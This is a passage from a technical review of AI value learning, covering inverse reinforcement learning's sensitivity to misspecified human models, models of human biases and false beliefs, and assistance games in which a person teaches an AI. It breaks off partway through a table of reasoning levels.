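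*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can make the learned reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two rewards can be about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate initially expected the effect to be small when the parameters were nearly right. The discount factor result does not hold in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an AI can hardly avoid some error in the discount factor.

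They also prove that a slight error in the observed policy can reverse the learned ranking under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how strong preferences are. Someone who very slightly prefers tea behaves almost identically to someone who very slightly prefers coffee, so a small error can make one look like the other. The measure counts this as a complete reversal, although neither person would mind much if they were given the other drink.

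Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, though they also begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. When actions are continuous, they can construct a person who differs from the model as little as they like, yet the reward learned from that person's actions has a squared error more than half the maximum. This person overvalues only the actions in the data and those within a tiny range around each, a bias that a real person is unlikely to have.

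They then prove that the error stays in proportion under one further condition. The expected squared error in the reward parameter is at most

(2/c) · E[KL(true choices ‖ assumed choices)]

where the average is over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter has begun to make an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail in very simple tasks. On one three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

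For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound the KL term by 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the believed transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The bound grows only linearly with that error, but the multiplier is 75,000 in their grid experiments, which have five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the actual size of the KL term, so the argument depends more on the experiments.

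In those experiments, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, and small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from the policy's behaviour, using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The inference improved as the model got closer to the imitation. However, the unknown reward was only a single number, and the policy was trained on all the players' data together.

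The two groups' apparent disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. This excludes the pairs of equally good rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorems depend on, such as the modest and the enormous penalty for fetching a ladder. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They accept, however, that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples. An AI that needs to learn only the position of a landing pad can probably manage with a roughly correct model of the person. We have much less reason for confidence if it has to learn what someone values in general, because any restriction tight enough to help might exclude that person's actual values.

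### Modelling the mistakes

Better models of people start from the mistakes that psychologists have documented. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models temptation by counting a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a higher k means a more impatient person. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and time in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

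Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee that they will give in to temptation from people who do not. A naive person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Under a standard model, both routes look like errors, although both people prefer the café when they set out.

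The AI infers preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness together:

P(U, b, k, Y, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, b, k, Y, α) · P(U, b, k, Y, α)

Here U is what the person values, b is what they believe about the world, Y is whether they are naive, sophisticated or not tempted at all, and α plays the role of β. In one example, the person ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Using a model without temptation, the AI would infer that they prefer doughnuts, but with this model the probability that they prefer the café is 0.59. This is only slightly better than even, though it rises if the AI initially considers very random behaviour unlikely.

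A person's beliefs can also explain their choices. If a noodle shop along the longer route is closed, the person may be avoiding doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The AI cannot tell which from a single walk, so it keeps both possibilities open.

Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. The participants rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations. This shows that the model's inferences resemble ordinary judgement, but not that the judgement is correct, because the walker was hypothetical and there were no real values to check it against. The model also makes the normative assumption that a person's values are what they would choose without the discounting. Someone who thinks that a doughnut now is a good reason to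 change plans could reject that assumption.

A person's bias can help an AI infer their values if the AI models the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent biases as changes to the calculation of an action's value. An optimist gives good outcomes too high a probability, and a short-sighted person uses too low a discount factor. They simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible rewards, and measured how much probability the AI gave to the true one. With enough data, every type of bias but one had at least one setting at which the AI learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which distorts gains and losses.

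The tea example shows how this can happen. Suppose one person values good tea at 10 and another at 4, while both value poor tea at 2 and dislike fetching the ladder by 1. With γ = 0.9, fetching the ladder is worth 8 to the first and 2.6 to the second, so if they are rational, both fetch it and the AI cannot tell them apart. If they are short-sighted, with γ = 0.5, fetching it is worth 4 to the first but only 1 to the second, so the second takes the poor tea instead. The AI can now tell them apart by their choices, but if it wrongly took the second person to be patient, it would conclude that good tea was worth less than about 3.3 to them.

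Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias but getting its strength somewhat wrong was still better than assuming noise. All of these results come from simulated people, because scoring an inference about a real person would require knowing that person's true reward. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, researchers cannot find that out without first assuming which biases the person has.

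### Simplified pictures of the world

People save effort by planning with a simplified picture of a situation, and some of their apparent mistakes come from what that picture leaves out. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this picture a construal and gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. If an observer assumes the person has noticed the lane, the person seems to want to be hit by a bicycle. Rane and colleagues argue that an AI has to work out which concepts a person is using before it can learn what they value.

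Formally, the person plans with simplified dynamics T̃ in place of the true dynamics T, and the AI infers the two unknowns together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

where ζ is the path they took. In the paper's main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but in some places she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she does not notice that buildings can be unlocked, she settles for fast food. The researchers simulated this on three grids. Alice reached her preferred goal on only one of them, and an AI that inferred only rewards concluded with confidence that she preferred the other goal. An AI that also considered whether she noticed the shortcuts got her preference right.

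Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. Between 98% and 99% identified the preferred goal in the three easier cases, and 70% did in the case that had misled the simpler AI. Across the four cases, people's average judgements had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model, but four points are very few for comparing correlations. The instructions also told participants that travellers might overlook the shortcuts and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can explain a choice by an overlooked shortcut once they know this is possible, but not that they would think of it themselves.

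### False beliefs about how the world works

A person can also pay full attention to a situation and still be wrong about what their actions will do. The AI can use the same formula to infer the reward and the believed dynamics together, with T̃ now standing for a mistaken belief. For each pair of a reward and a set of dynamics, it works out how a person who held both would act, and it raises the probability of the pairs that match the person's actual decisions. It then plans with the inferred reward and the real dynamics.

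*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang, describes a method from Gong and Zhang (2020) that estimates a person's reward and their believed dynamics at the same time. The method uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated posterior with a simpler distribution. Gong and Zhang showed that an AI that ignores a person's false beliefs can infer the opposite of their real preferences.

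Joint inference still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a false belief is another part of the planner. Suppose someone takes a long detour to avoid the edge of a cliff. They may believe the ground is slippery, or they may dislike edges. An AI free to invent any belief could explain almost any route, so it needs a short list of plausible beliefs or a situation that separates the explanations. If the person could see a solid railing along the edge, someone afraid of slipping would probably take the short path, while someone who disliked edges would still avoid it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoid the ambiguity in another way. Their AI begins with tasks where it already knows what the person wants, infers their beliefs about dynamics from how they act, and then uses those beliefs to infer what they want in new tasks. The method relies on the beliefs staying the same across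 tasks. Hong and colleagues report that learning the beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate.

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect the feedback people give. They recruited 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, with an average age of 20. Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The goal was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps that looked either grassy or icy, then recorded their initial beliefs and one set of routes they drew. Each participant then received a randomly chosen message saying either that the ground was stable or that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs.

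Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that blocked Elfie's plan and forced a new one. The researchers scored each response by whether it was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

The message changed what people believed, and people who thought slipping more likely gave feedback that favoured safer routes. The indirect effect, meaning the part of the message's effect that passed through the stated belief, averaged −0.460 standard deviations (95% interval −0.649 to −0.283). It is negative because telling people the ground was safe moved their feedback towards the shorter, riskier routes. The indirect effect was −0.593 on grassy maps and −0.327 on icy ones, a difference that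 was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably would not remove the problem.

The message also affected feedback independently of the stated belief, by −0.475 on grassy maps and −0.662 on icy ones. On average, the measured belief accounts for about 45% of the total effect. One rating on a five-point scale may have missed part of what people believed. Some participants may also have followed the message as if it were advice, although the researchers had worded it as a description of the ground. They assigned the message at random, so the change in feedback can be attributed to it. The estimate of belief's share is weaker, because they measured belief after the message and did not assign it separately.

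The trial did not include training an AI on the feedback, so it does not show how wrong a learned reward would have been. It was also limited to planning, so participants never saw Elfie walk a route and had no chance to correct a false belief. In ordinary use, a person might see the AI walk safely along the edge and change their mind. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this would always happen, since people often hold on to beliefs about risk despite evidence against them, and a cautious person might stop the AI every time it approached the edge.

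## What changes when learning values becomes a game between the person and the AI?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the AI weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is odd when the person wants the AI to learn. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching AI very little. If they wanted the AI to make the coffee tomorrow, they would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The AI might ask what a button does, or make a bad first cup with the person's guidance. Inverse reinforcement learning has no place for this teaching, asking and practice, because the person only acts and the AI only watches.

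There is also a simpler problem with an AI that infers the person's reward and adopts it as its own. If the person wants coffee, the AI would try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to the person.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve both problems by making the person and the AI players in one game. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states s, which both players can see
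- a set of actions aᴾ for the person and a separate set of actions aᴬ for the AI
- dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after the two actions
- a reward parameter θ, which only the person sees and which never changes
- a single reward R(s, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ), which counts for both players
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the person's values, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

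At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, the person moves first and the AI responds. The AI's policy can depend on every state and action so far, but not on the rewards, because otherwise the AI could work out θ from them.

The two players look for the pair of policies, πᴾ for the person and πᴬ for the AI, that maximises

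J(πᴾ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴾₜ, aᴬₜ; θ) ]

where E averages over the prior, the dynamics and any randomness in the policies. Nothing in this formula mentions teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach because an AI that knows θ will earn them more reward, and the AI has a reason to learn because the person's reward is also its own. Under some conditions, its uncertainty about θ also gives it a reason to let the person stop it.

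Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but the employee has wishes of their own. The AI in an assistance game has none, so conflict arises only because it doesn't know θ. If someone could write θ down correctly, they could program it into the AI and wouldn't need the game.

### Why the AI's belief is enough

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which the person knows from the start. The person also sees everything the AI sees, so they can work out what the AI believes.

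Let B be the AI's belief about θ. After the person acts, the AI updates it by Bayes' rule:

B′(θ) ∝ πᴾ(aᴾ | s, B, θ) · B(θ)

This is the same update as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that the person's policy now depends on B as well as on the state, because the person considers how the AI will respond.

Suppose that two different histories lead to the same state and the same B. What can happen next depends only on the current state, θ and the players' future actions. The AI can learn nothing more about these from the history, so the players gain nothing by acting differently after one history than after the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy depends only on the current state and B, and the person's depends only on those and θ.

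Their proof turns the two-player game into a problem with one player. A cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows how this works. A person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, the person and the AI can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The AI does not know which dish the person wants.

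A hypothetical coordinator sees the kitchen and everyone's actions but, like the AI, does not know the dish. Before each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action, such as "prepare meat", and gives the person a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person then follows the rule for the dish they want. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent cannot see the full state and must plan using a probability distribution over it. The full state here is the state of the kitchen together with θ, which is hidden from the coordinator.

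The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies the players might use, because it sees the same history and can specify the person's response to every θ in the rule. The players can also reproduce any plan the coordinator might use, by each working out what it would have told them. Solving the POMDP therefore gives the best pair of policies. The coordinator and the AI have the same information, so they have the same belief about θ.

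The coordinator's problem is hard because its number of options grows exponentially with the number of dishes. With four actions per player and two dishes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person and 4 actions for the AI, or 64 combinations at each step. With ten dishes, there are over four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor, but planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation.

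### Demonstrating and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to ask whether someone who acts optimally on their own is also a good teacher. In the apprenticeship games they study, a learning phase is followed by a phase in which the AI acts alone. If the person acts in the first phase as they would alone, the AI's best response is to estimate θ with inverse reinforcement learning, then plan for the average reward under that estimate. But the person's best response to that AI may be to act differently than they would alone.

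The proof uses an example in which a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. First the person makes two items, in any combination. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A person acting as if alone makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An AI that expects this responds to two staples by making 90 more staples, to two paperclips by making 90 more paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 more of each. The person is therefore choosing between totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, and 51 of each.

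A person with θ = 0.49 values two staples at 1.02 and one of each item at 1, so they lose 0.02 by making one of each. But the AI responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The person gains overall whenever 51 of each is worth more than 92 of the item they prefer, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. In this range, the person does best by giving the AI a slightly inefficient demonstration.

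The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the benefit in this one is small. About 11% of people fall in the range where teaching differs from acting alone. Averaged over everyone, teaching raises the total reward from 69 to about 69.3.

The benefit was much larger in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each game, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the AI watched. The AI then took control, starting from a random square. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ was the list of weights. Each feature depended on the square's distance to a known point. The experiment used 500 random sets of weights for each number of features.

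The AI always used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so it never allowed for the possibility that the person was teaching. One simulated person just collected as much reward as they could. The other chose the path ζ that maximised

θ · f(ζ) − η · ‖f̄(θ) − f(ζ)‖²

Here f(ζ) is the count of features along the path, and f̄(θ) is the average count the AI would expect from someone with weights θ. The constant η sets how much reward the person will give up to make their path look typical of those weights. In one example, the first person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the AI learned where that spot was but little else, while the second visited both good areas.

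Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the average results. The regret compares the AI with one that knew the true weights.

| Simulated person | Features | Regret | Error in the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 3 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Teaches | 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Acts as if alone | 10 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Teaches | 10 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, teaching removed nearly three quarters of the regret but hardly improved the estimate of the weights. The AI learned to act well on this grid without learning much about the person's values in detail, which could cause problems if it later had to act elsewhere.

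The researchers also varied β, which sets how rational the AI assumes the person to be. Teaching worked best at an intermediate level. At β = 0 the AI learns nothing. An AI that assumes near-perfect behaviour predicts the same path for people with many different values, so the person can't show it which of those values they hold.

These results probably overstate what real people would achieve, because the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the AI was using and could calculate what the AI expected to see. The experiment does show that an AI can benefit from teaching even if it treats the teaching as an ordinary demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to deliberately depart from expert behaviour. The AI could learn still more if it also interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

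### Learning first or helping at once

In an apprenticeship game, as in most reward-learning methods, the AI first estimates a reward and then acts on it. The general game doesn't separate learning from acting. The players can still use any plan that was possible with separate phases, so their best joint plan is at least as good and may be better.

The cooking game shows how the AI can save time by helping while it learns. The AI doesn't know whether the person wants soup or a sandwich, but both need bread and meat, so it can prepare one of these straight away while it watches what the person does. If the person wants soup and starts with the tomatoes, the two of them can finish in two steps, rather than the three it would take if the AI spent the first step only watching.

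An AI that learns a person's values while helping them can focus on reducing the uncertainty that matters for its own decisions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which describes an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decisions to the person, draws on work by Shah and colleagues to make this point. An AI designed only to estimate θ accurately has no reason to prefer a question about tomorrow's tea to one about a tea that nobody sells.

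The tea example from earlier shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose the AI can climb ladders. For an owner who cares about quality, tea from the near leaves is worth 2 and fetching the ladder is worth 8. For an owner who doesn't, the near leaves are worth 5 and fetching the ladder is worth 3.5. The AI can also ask whether the owner cares about quality. Asking annoys the owner, which reduces the value by 0.5, but the owner answers immediately and truthfully.

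| Probability that the owner cares | Use the near leaves | Fetch the ladder | Ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.85 | 3.73 | 4.65 |
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.45 | 7.33 | 7.05 |

The AI should ask only in the middle case. In the others it is still unsure, but the answer probably wouldn't change what it does, so asking isn't worth the annoyance.

The AI can also have a reason to keep its options open when it will get evidence without asking. Suppose the probability is 0.5, and the owner is about to come into the kitchen and do something that will show which tea they want. Fetching the ladder now is worth 5.75. Waiting one step and then making the right tea is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 5.85, so the AI should wait, perhaps while filling the kettle. An AI that planned for the average reward, as if it would never learn anything more, would fetch the ladder.

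Separating learning from acting has some advantages. Planning is easier if the AI doesn't have to consider everything it might learn later. Developers can also test a learned reward before any AI acts on it, whereas an AI that learns while acting can do damage while its model of the person is still wrong.

### What the game assumes

The game assumes that the person's values stay fixed and that both players know the AI's prior beliefs about those values. If the person's taste in tea changes, the AI will keep treating old choices as evidence about the new taste. If the person is wrong about the AI's prior beliefs, they will also misjudge what it has learned since, and may teach it the wrong things.

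The assumption of coordinated play is harder to satisfy. The best pair of policies is the one the two players would choose if they could agree on a plan before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players this way is clearly infeasible, although the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

It is not enough for the person and the AI to each respond as well as possible to the other. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example in which a person shows an AI the way to a target in a place with no lava, where several routes are equally good. The AI must later choose between an area with lava and an otherwise identical area without it. As far as the AI knows, the person is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it by the same amount.

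If the person picks among the best routes at random, the AI learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the AI has no evidence to use and ignores any signal from the person. They would do better if one route meant "lava is good" and another meant "lava is bad". The routes are equally good, so the person would lose nothing by signaling this way. But the opposite code would work just as well, and if the two used different codes, the AI would choose the wrong area every time.

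People and AIs might develop a shared code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who interact over many rounds. In each round, the person sees something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper gives each player a learning algorithm that needs no central planner. Together, the players are guaranteed to earn 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

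Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. The person also has to follow a suitable learning algorithm, which is a strong assumption about someone getting used to a new assistant.

### When the person is still learning what they like

Like inverse reinforcement learning, the game assumes that the person already knows θ, which leaves out people who are still finding out what they like. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) proposed a version of the game in which neither player knows the reward function and only the person experiences the rewards.

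An example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows how much this changes. Every morning, a person drinks either coffee or tea. They get a reward of 1 from the drink they enjoy and 0 from the other, but at first they don't know which one they enjoy. The AI can make one of the drinks before they get up. If it doesn't, they make their own, which lowers their reward by 0.1.

If the person knows their taste, the AI should watch for one day and then make whatever they chose. If they don't know it, their first choice is a guess, and an AI that copies it forever gives them only 0.5 a day on average, less than the 0.9 a day they could get without help once they knew their taste. The best plan is for the AI to make a drink on the first day so that the person can find out whether they like it, let them choose on the second day, and make the drink they chose from then on. They get 1 a day from the third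 day.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple, general form of this problem. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, each with its own unknown average reward. In each round, the person suggests an arm, and the AI pulls either that arm or another one. The person then sees which arm the AI pulled and the reward it gave, but the AI never sees the reward.

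If the person knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the AI can help simply by pulling whichever arm they have suggested most often. The expected total loss then stays finite however long they play. This strategy can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose one arm always gives a known reward and the other is better on average but gives a poor reward the first time. The person suggests the known arm and the AI pulls it. Each time this happens, the AI treats that arm more firmly as the favourite, and the person may never try the better arm again.

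The AI can avoid this by exploring on the person's behalf. It tries every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the one the person has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the person suggests the arm with the best average to date more often than any other.

They also found that the people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who sticks with an arm after a win and switches to another at random after a loss does poorly alone, because they leave even the best arm whenever it fails to pay. But if every payment is either 1 or 0, the AI can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull paid. It therefore has as much information as if it had seen the payments itself, so the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

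The researchers tested this with simulated learners, four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a separate AI to help each type of learner, and another to help someone who already knew the best arm but occasionally chose a different one by mistake. The table shows how much each AI changed the total reward, compared with the learner playing alone.

| How the person learns | AI trained for this learner | AI trained for someone who knows the best arm |
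|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might still turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the person who switched after every loss had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. Even with the right model of the near-optimal learner, the AI made that learner slightly worse off, because the training method found only approximately optimal policies. In four of the five cases, an AI that wrongly assumed the person knew their preferences was worse than no help. Some errors about how the person learns did less harm. For example, the AI trained for the first type of learner also helped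 the next three.

In a variant where the AI could either pull an arm or let the person pull one, it learned much the same plan as in the coffee example. It first pulled different arms so the person could learn about them, then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the person seemed to prefer.

The learner who switches after a loss also depends on coordination. Someone who switched after a win and stayed after a loss would give the AI as much information. But if the AI expected the first pattern and the person followed the second, it would read every win as a loss, and Hadfield-Menell notes that the pair could end up with the lowest possible reward. This is less likely when the person pulls some of the arms directly, because leaving a good arm to send a signal then means giving up reward.

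Chan's later review of the paper, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, is mixed. Chan still thinks that people often learn their preferences by experience and that an AI needs to allow for this. Chan most values the result that an AI that ignores the person's learning can leave them permanently worse off. However, Chan worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, since it has no environment beyond the arms, and considers it fairly obvious that an informative partner can be easier to help than a skilled one. The paper also trained a neural network on simulated learners and let it find a strategy, so it did not address how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm. Chan would now replace several of the theorems and some of the simulations with a simple test on data from real people.

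## How does the person's picture of what the AI believes change what their actions mean?

In an assistance game, the person's best action depends on both the state and what the AI currently believes about θ. This makes their actions harder to interpret. An owner who passes over the near leaves and fetches the ladder may just be making tea, or may be correcting an AI that is wrong about their taste. An owner who does nothing may be satisfied, or may be waiting for the AI to act because they think it already understands. To tell these cases apart, the AI needs a model of what the person thinks it believes and how they expect it to react.

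A person is pedagogic if they choose actions partly for their effect on the AI's belief. An AI is pragmatic if it interprets the person's actions with this in mind, and literal if it interprets them as if the person were not trying to inform it.

### Solving for both sides at once

The person can't work out what an action will teach the AI without knowing how the AI will interpret it, and the AI can't interpret the action without knowing why the person would choose it. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models the same mutual dependence between a teacher and a learner. The teacher tends to pick examples that make the learner confident of the right answer, and the learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that such a teacher would have picked the example.

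Suppose a teacher has either "tea" or "hot drinks" in mind, with equal probability, and can give one example, a cup of tea or a cup of coffee. Tea fits both ideas, but coffee fits only "hot drinks". If the learner assumes the teacher picks any true example at random, seeing tea raises the probability of "tea" to 2/3. A teacher who knows this and means "hot drinks" will favour coffee and give tea only a quarter of the time. A learner who knows that will raise the probability of "tea" to 4/5 after seeing tea. Further rounds of this reasoning give 6/7, then 8/9, and the probability approaches 1. The limit is a fixed point, a pair of strategies that another round would not change. The theory describes only where the reasoning ends up, so people don't have to go through the rounds in their heads.

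Fisac and colleagues adapted this solution to assistance games, with one important change. The teacher wants the learner to understand, whereas the person in an assistance game wants a good outcome, and cares about the AI's understanding only as far as it helps. The person therefore weighs actions by their value Q, which includes the effect on the AI's belief B:

P(aᴾ | s, B, aᴬ, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, B, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ))

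The AI moves first in each turn, and the person sees its action aᴬ before choosing their own action aᴾ. Fisac and colleagues justify this order by noting that people can usually predict what a robot is about to do once it starts to move. The AI then uses these probabilities to update its belief from B to B′ by Bayes' rule, as before. The new belief affects what the AI does next, so it also affects the value of the person's action:

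Q(s, B, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ) = R(s, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, B′, aᴾ′, aᴬ′; θ)]

The primes mark the next turn, in which the AI takes the action with the highest expected value under B′ and the person again chooses according to the first formula. Q depends on B′, B′ depends on the person's choice probabilities, and those probabilities depend on Q, so all three have to be solved for together.

The calculation starts at the last turn, when no later action can benefit from what the AI learns, so Q is just the reward. It then works backwards, finding a fixed point for each earlier turn. This resembles solving a POMDP, except that the rule for updating the belief isn't known in advance and has to be found along with the Q-values.

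This reasoning may have several fixed points. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the AI to pick up a red or a blue object. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object's colour, but the reverse code is just as consistent. Shafto and colleagues choose among fixed points by specifying how the teacher would pick examples before the reasoning begins. Fisac and colleagues leave the problem open, but expect people to settle on whichever code seems most natural.

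### Cooking with an AI that has the wrong idea

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen. In the simplest case, the person wants either soup or salad. Both need toasted bread. Soup also needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. The person and the AI can both chop and slice, but only the AI can purée and toast, so the person can't make either dish alone.

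The person wants soup, but the AI starts out thinking they probably want salad. In the second turn, the person waits. A literal AI in this experiment assumes that the person acts as if the AI already knew the recipe. Such a person might wait because they expect the AI to add the spinach, so waiting doesn't count against salad, and the AI never corrects its mistake. A pragmatic AI reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear. It concludes that they want soup, and the two of them finish it. The person does the same things in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the AI interprets the wait differently.

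The researchers then computed how often the two players would cook the right meal when there were four recipes and the AI started with no idea which one the person wanted.

| Person | Literal AI, person not teaching | Pragmatic AI, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the person makes so many mistakes that both pairs do about as well as guessing one of four recipes at random. At β = 5, the pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the literal pair. It also succeeds more often than a literal AI paired with a person who never makes mistakes, so in this kitchen mutual understanding helped more than eliminating human error did.

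Both players change between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the AI's interpretation and how much from the person's teaching. The simulated person also chose by exactly the formula that the AI assumed, so the figures show what the pair can achieve when the AI's model of the person is right.

Malik and colleagues found a similar use of waiting in the sandwich and soup game. In their solution, the AI starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Malik and colleagues' method finds exact solutions, whereas Fisac and colleagues approximated by considering only certain values of the AI's belief. It also works for any person whose choice probabilities depend on the action values, not only for Boltzmann-rational people.

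Doing nothing would be a mistake for someone cooking alone. With the AI's help it causes no delay, because a sandwich needs three units of food and the two of them can prepare four in two steps. Preparing bread would look more useful but could mislead the AI, because bread goes into both dishes. The pair that used these signals always made the right dish, while a literal AI working with a person who cooked as if alone failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

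### How much a literal AI can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask when this kind of reasoning can identify the person's goal from a single action. They start from a person working alone and add one layer of reasoning at a time, rather than looking for a fixed point directly.

| Level | Player | What they assume about the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person working alone | Nothing |
| 1 | Literal AI | The person is at level 0 |
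| 2 | Pedagogic person | The AI is at level 1 |
| 3 | Pragmatic AI | The person is at level 2 |

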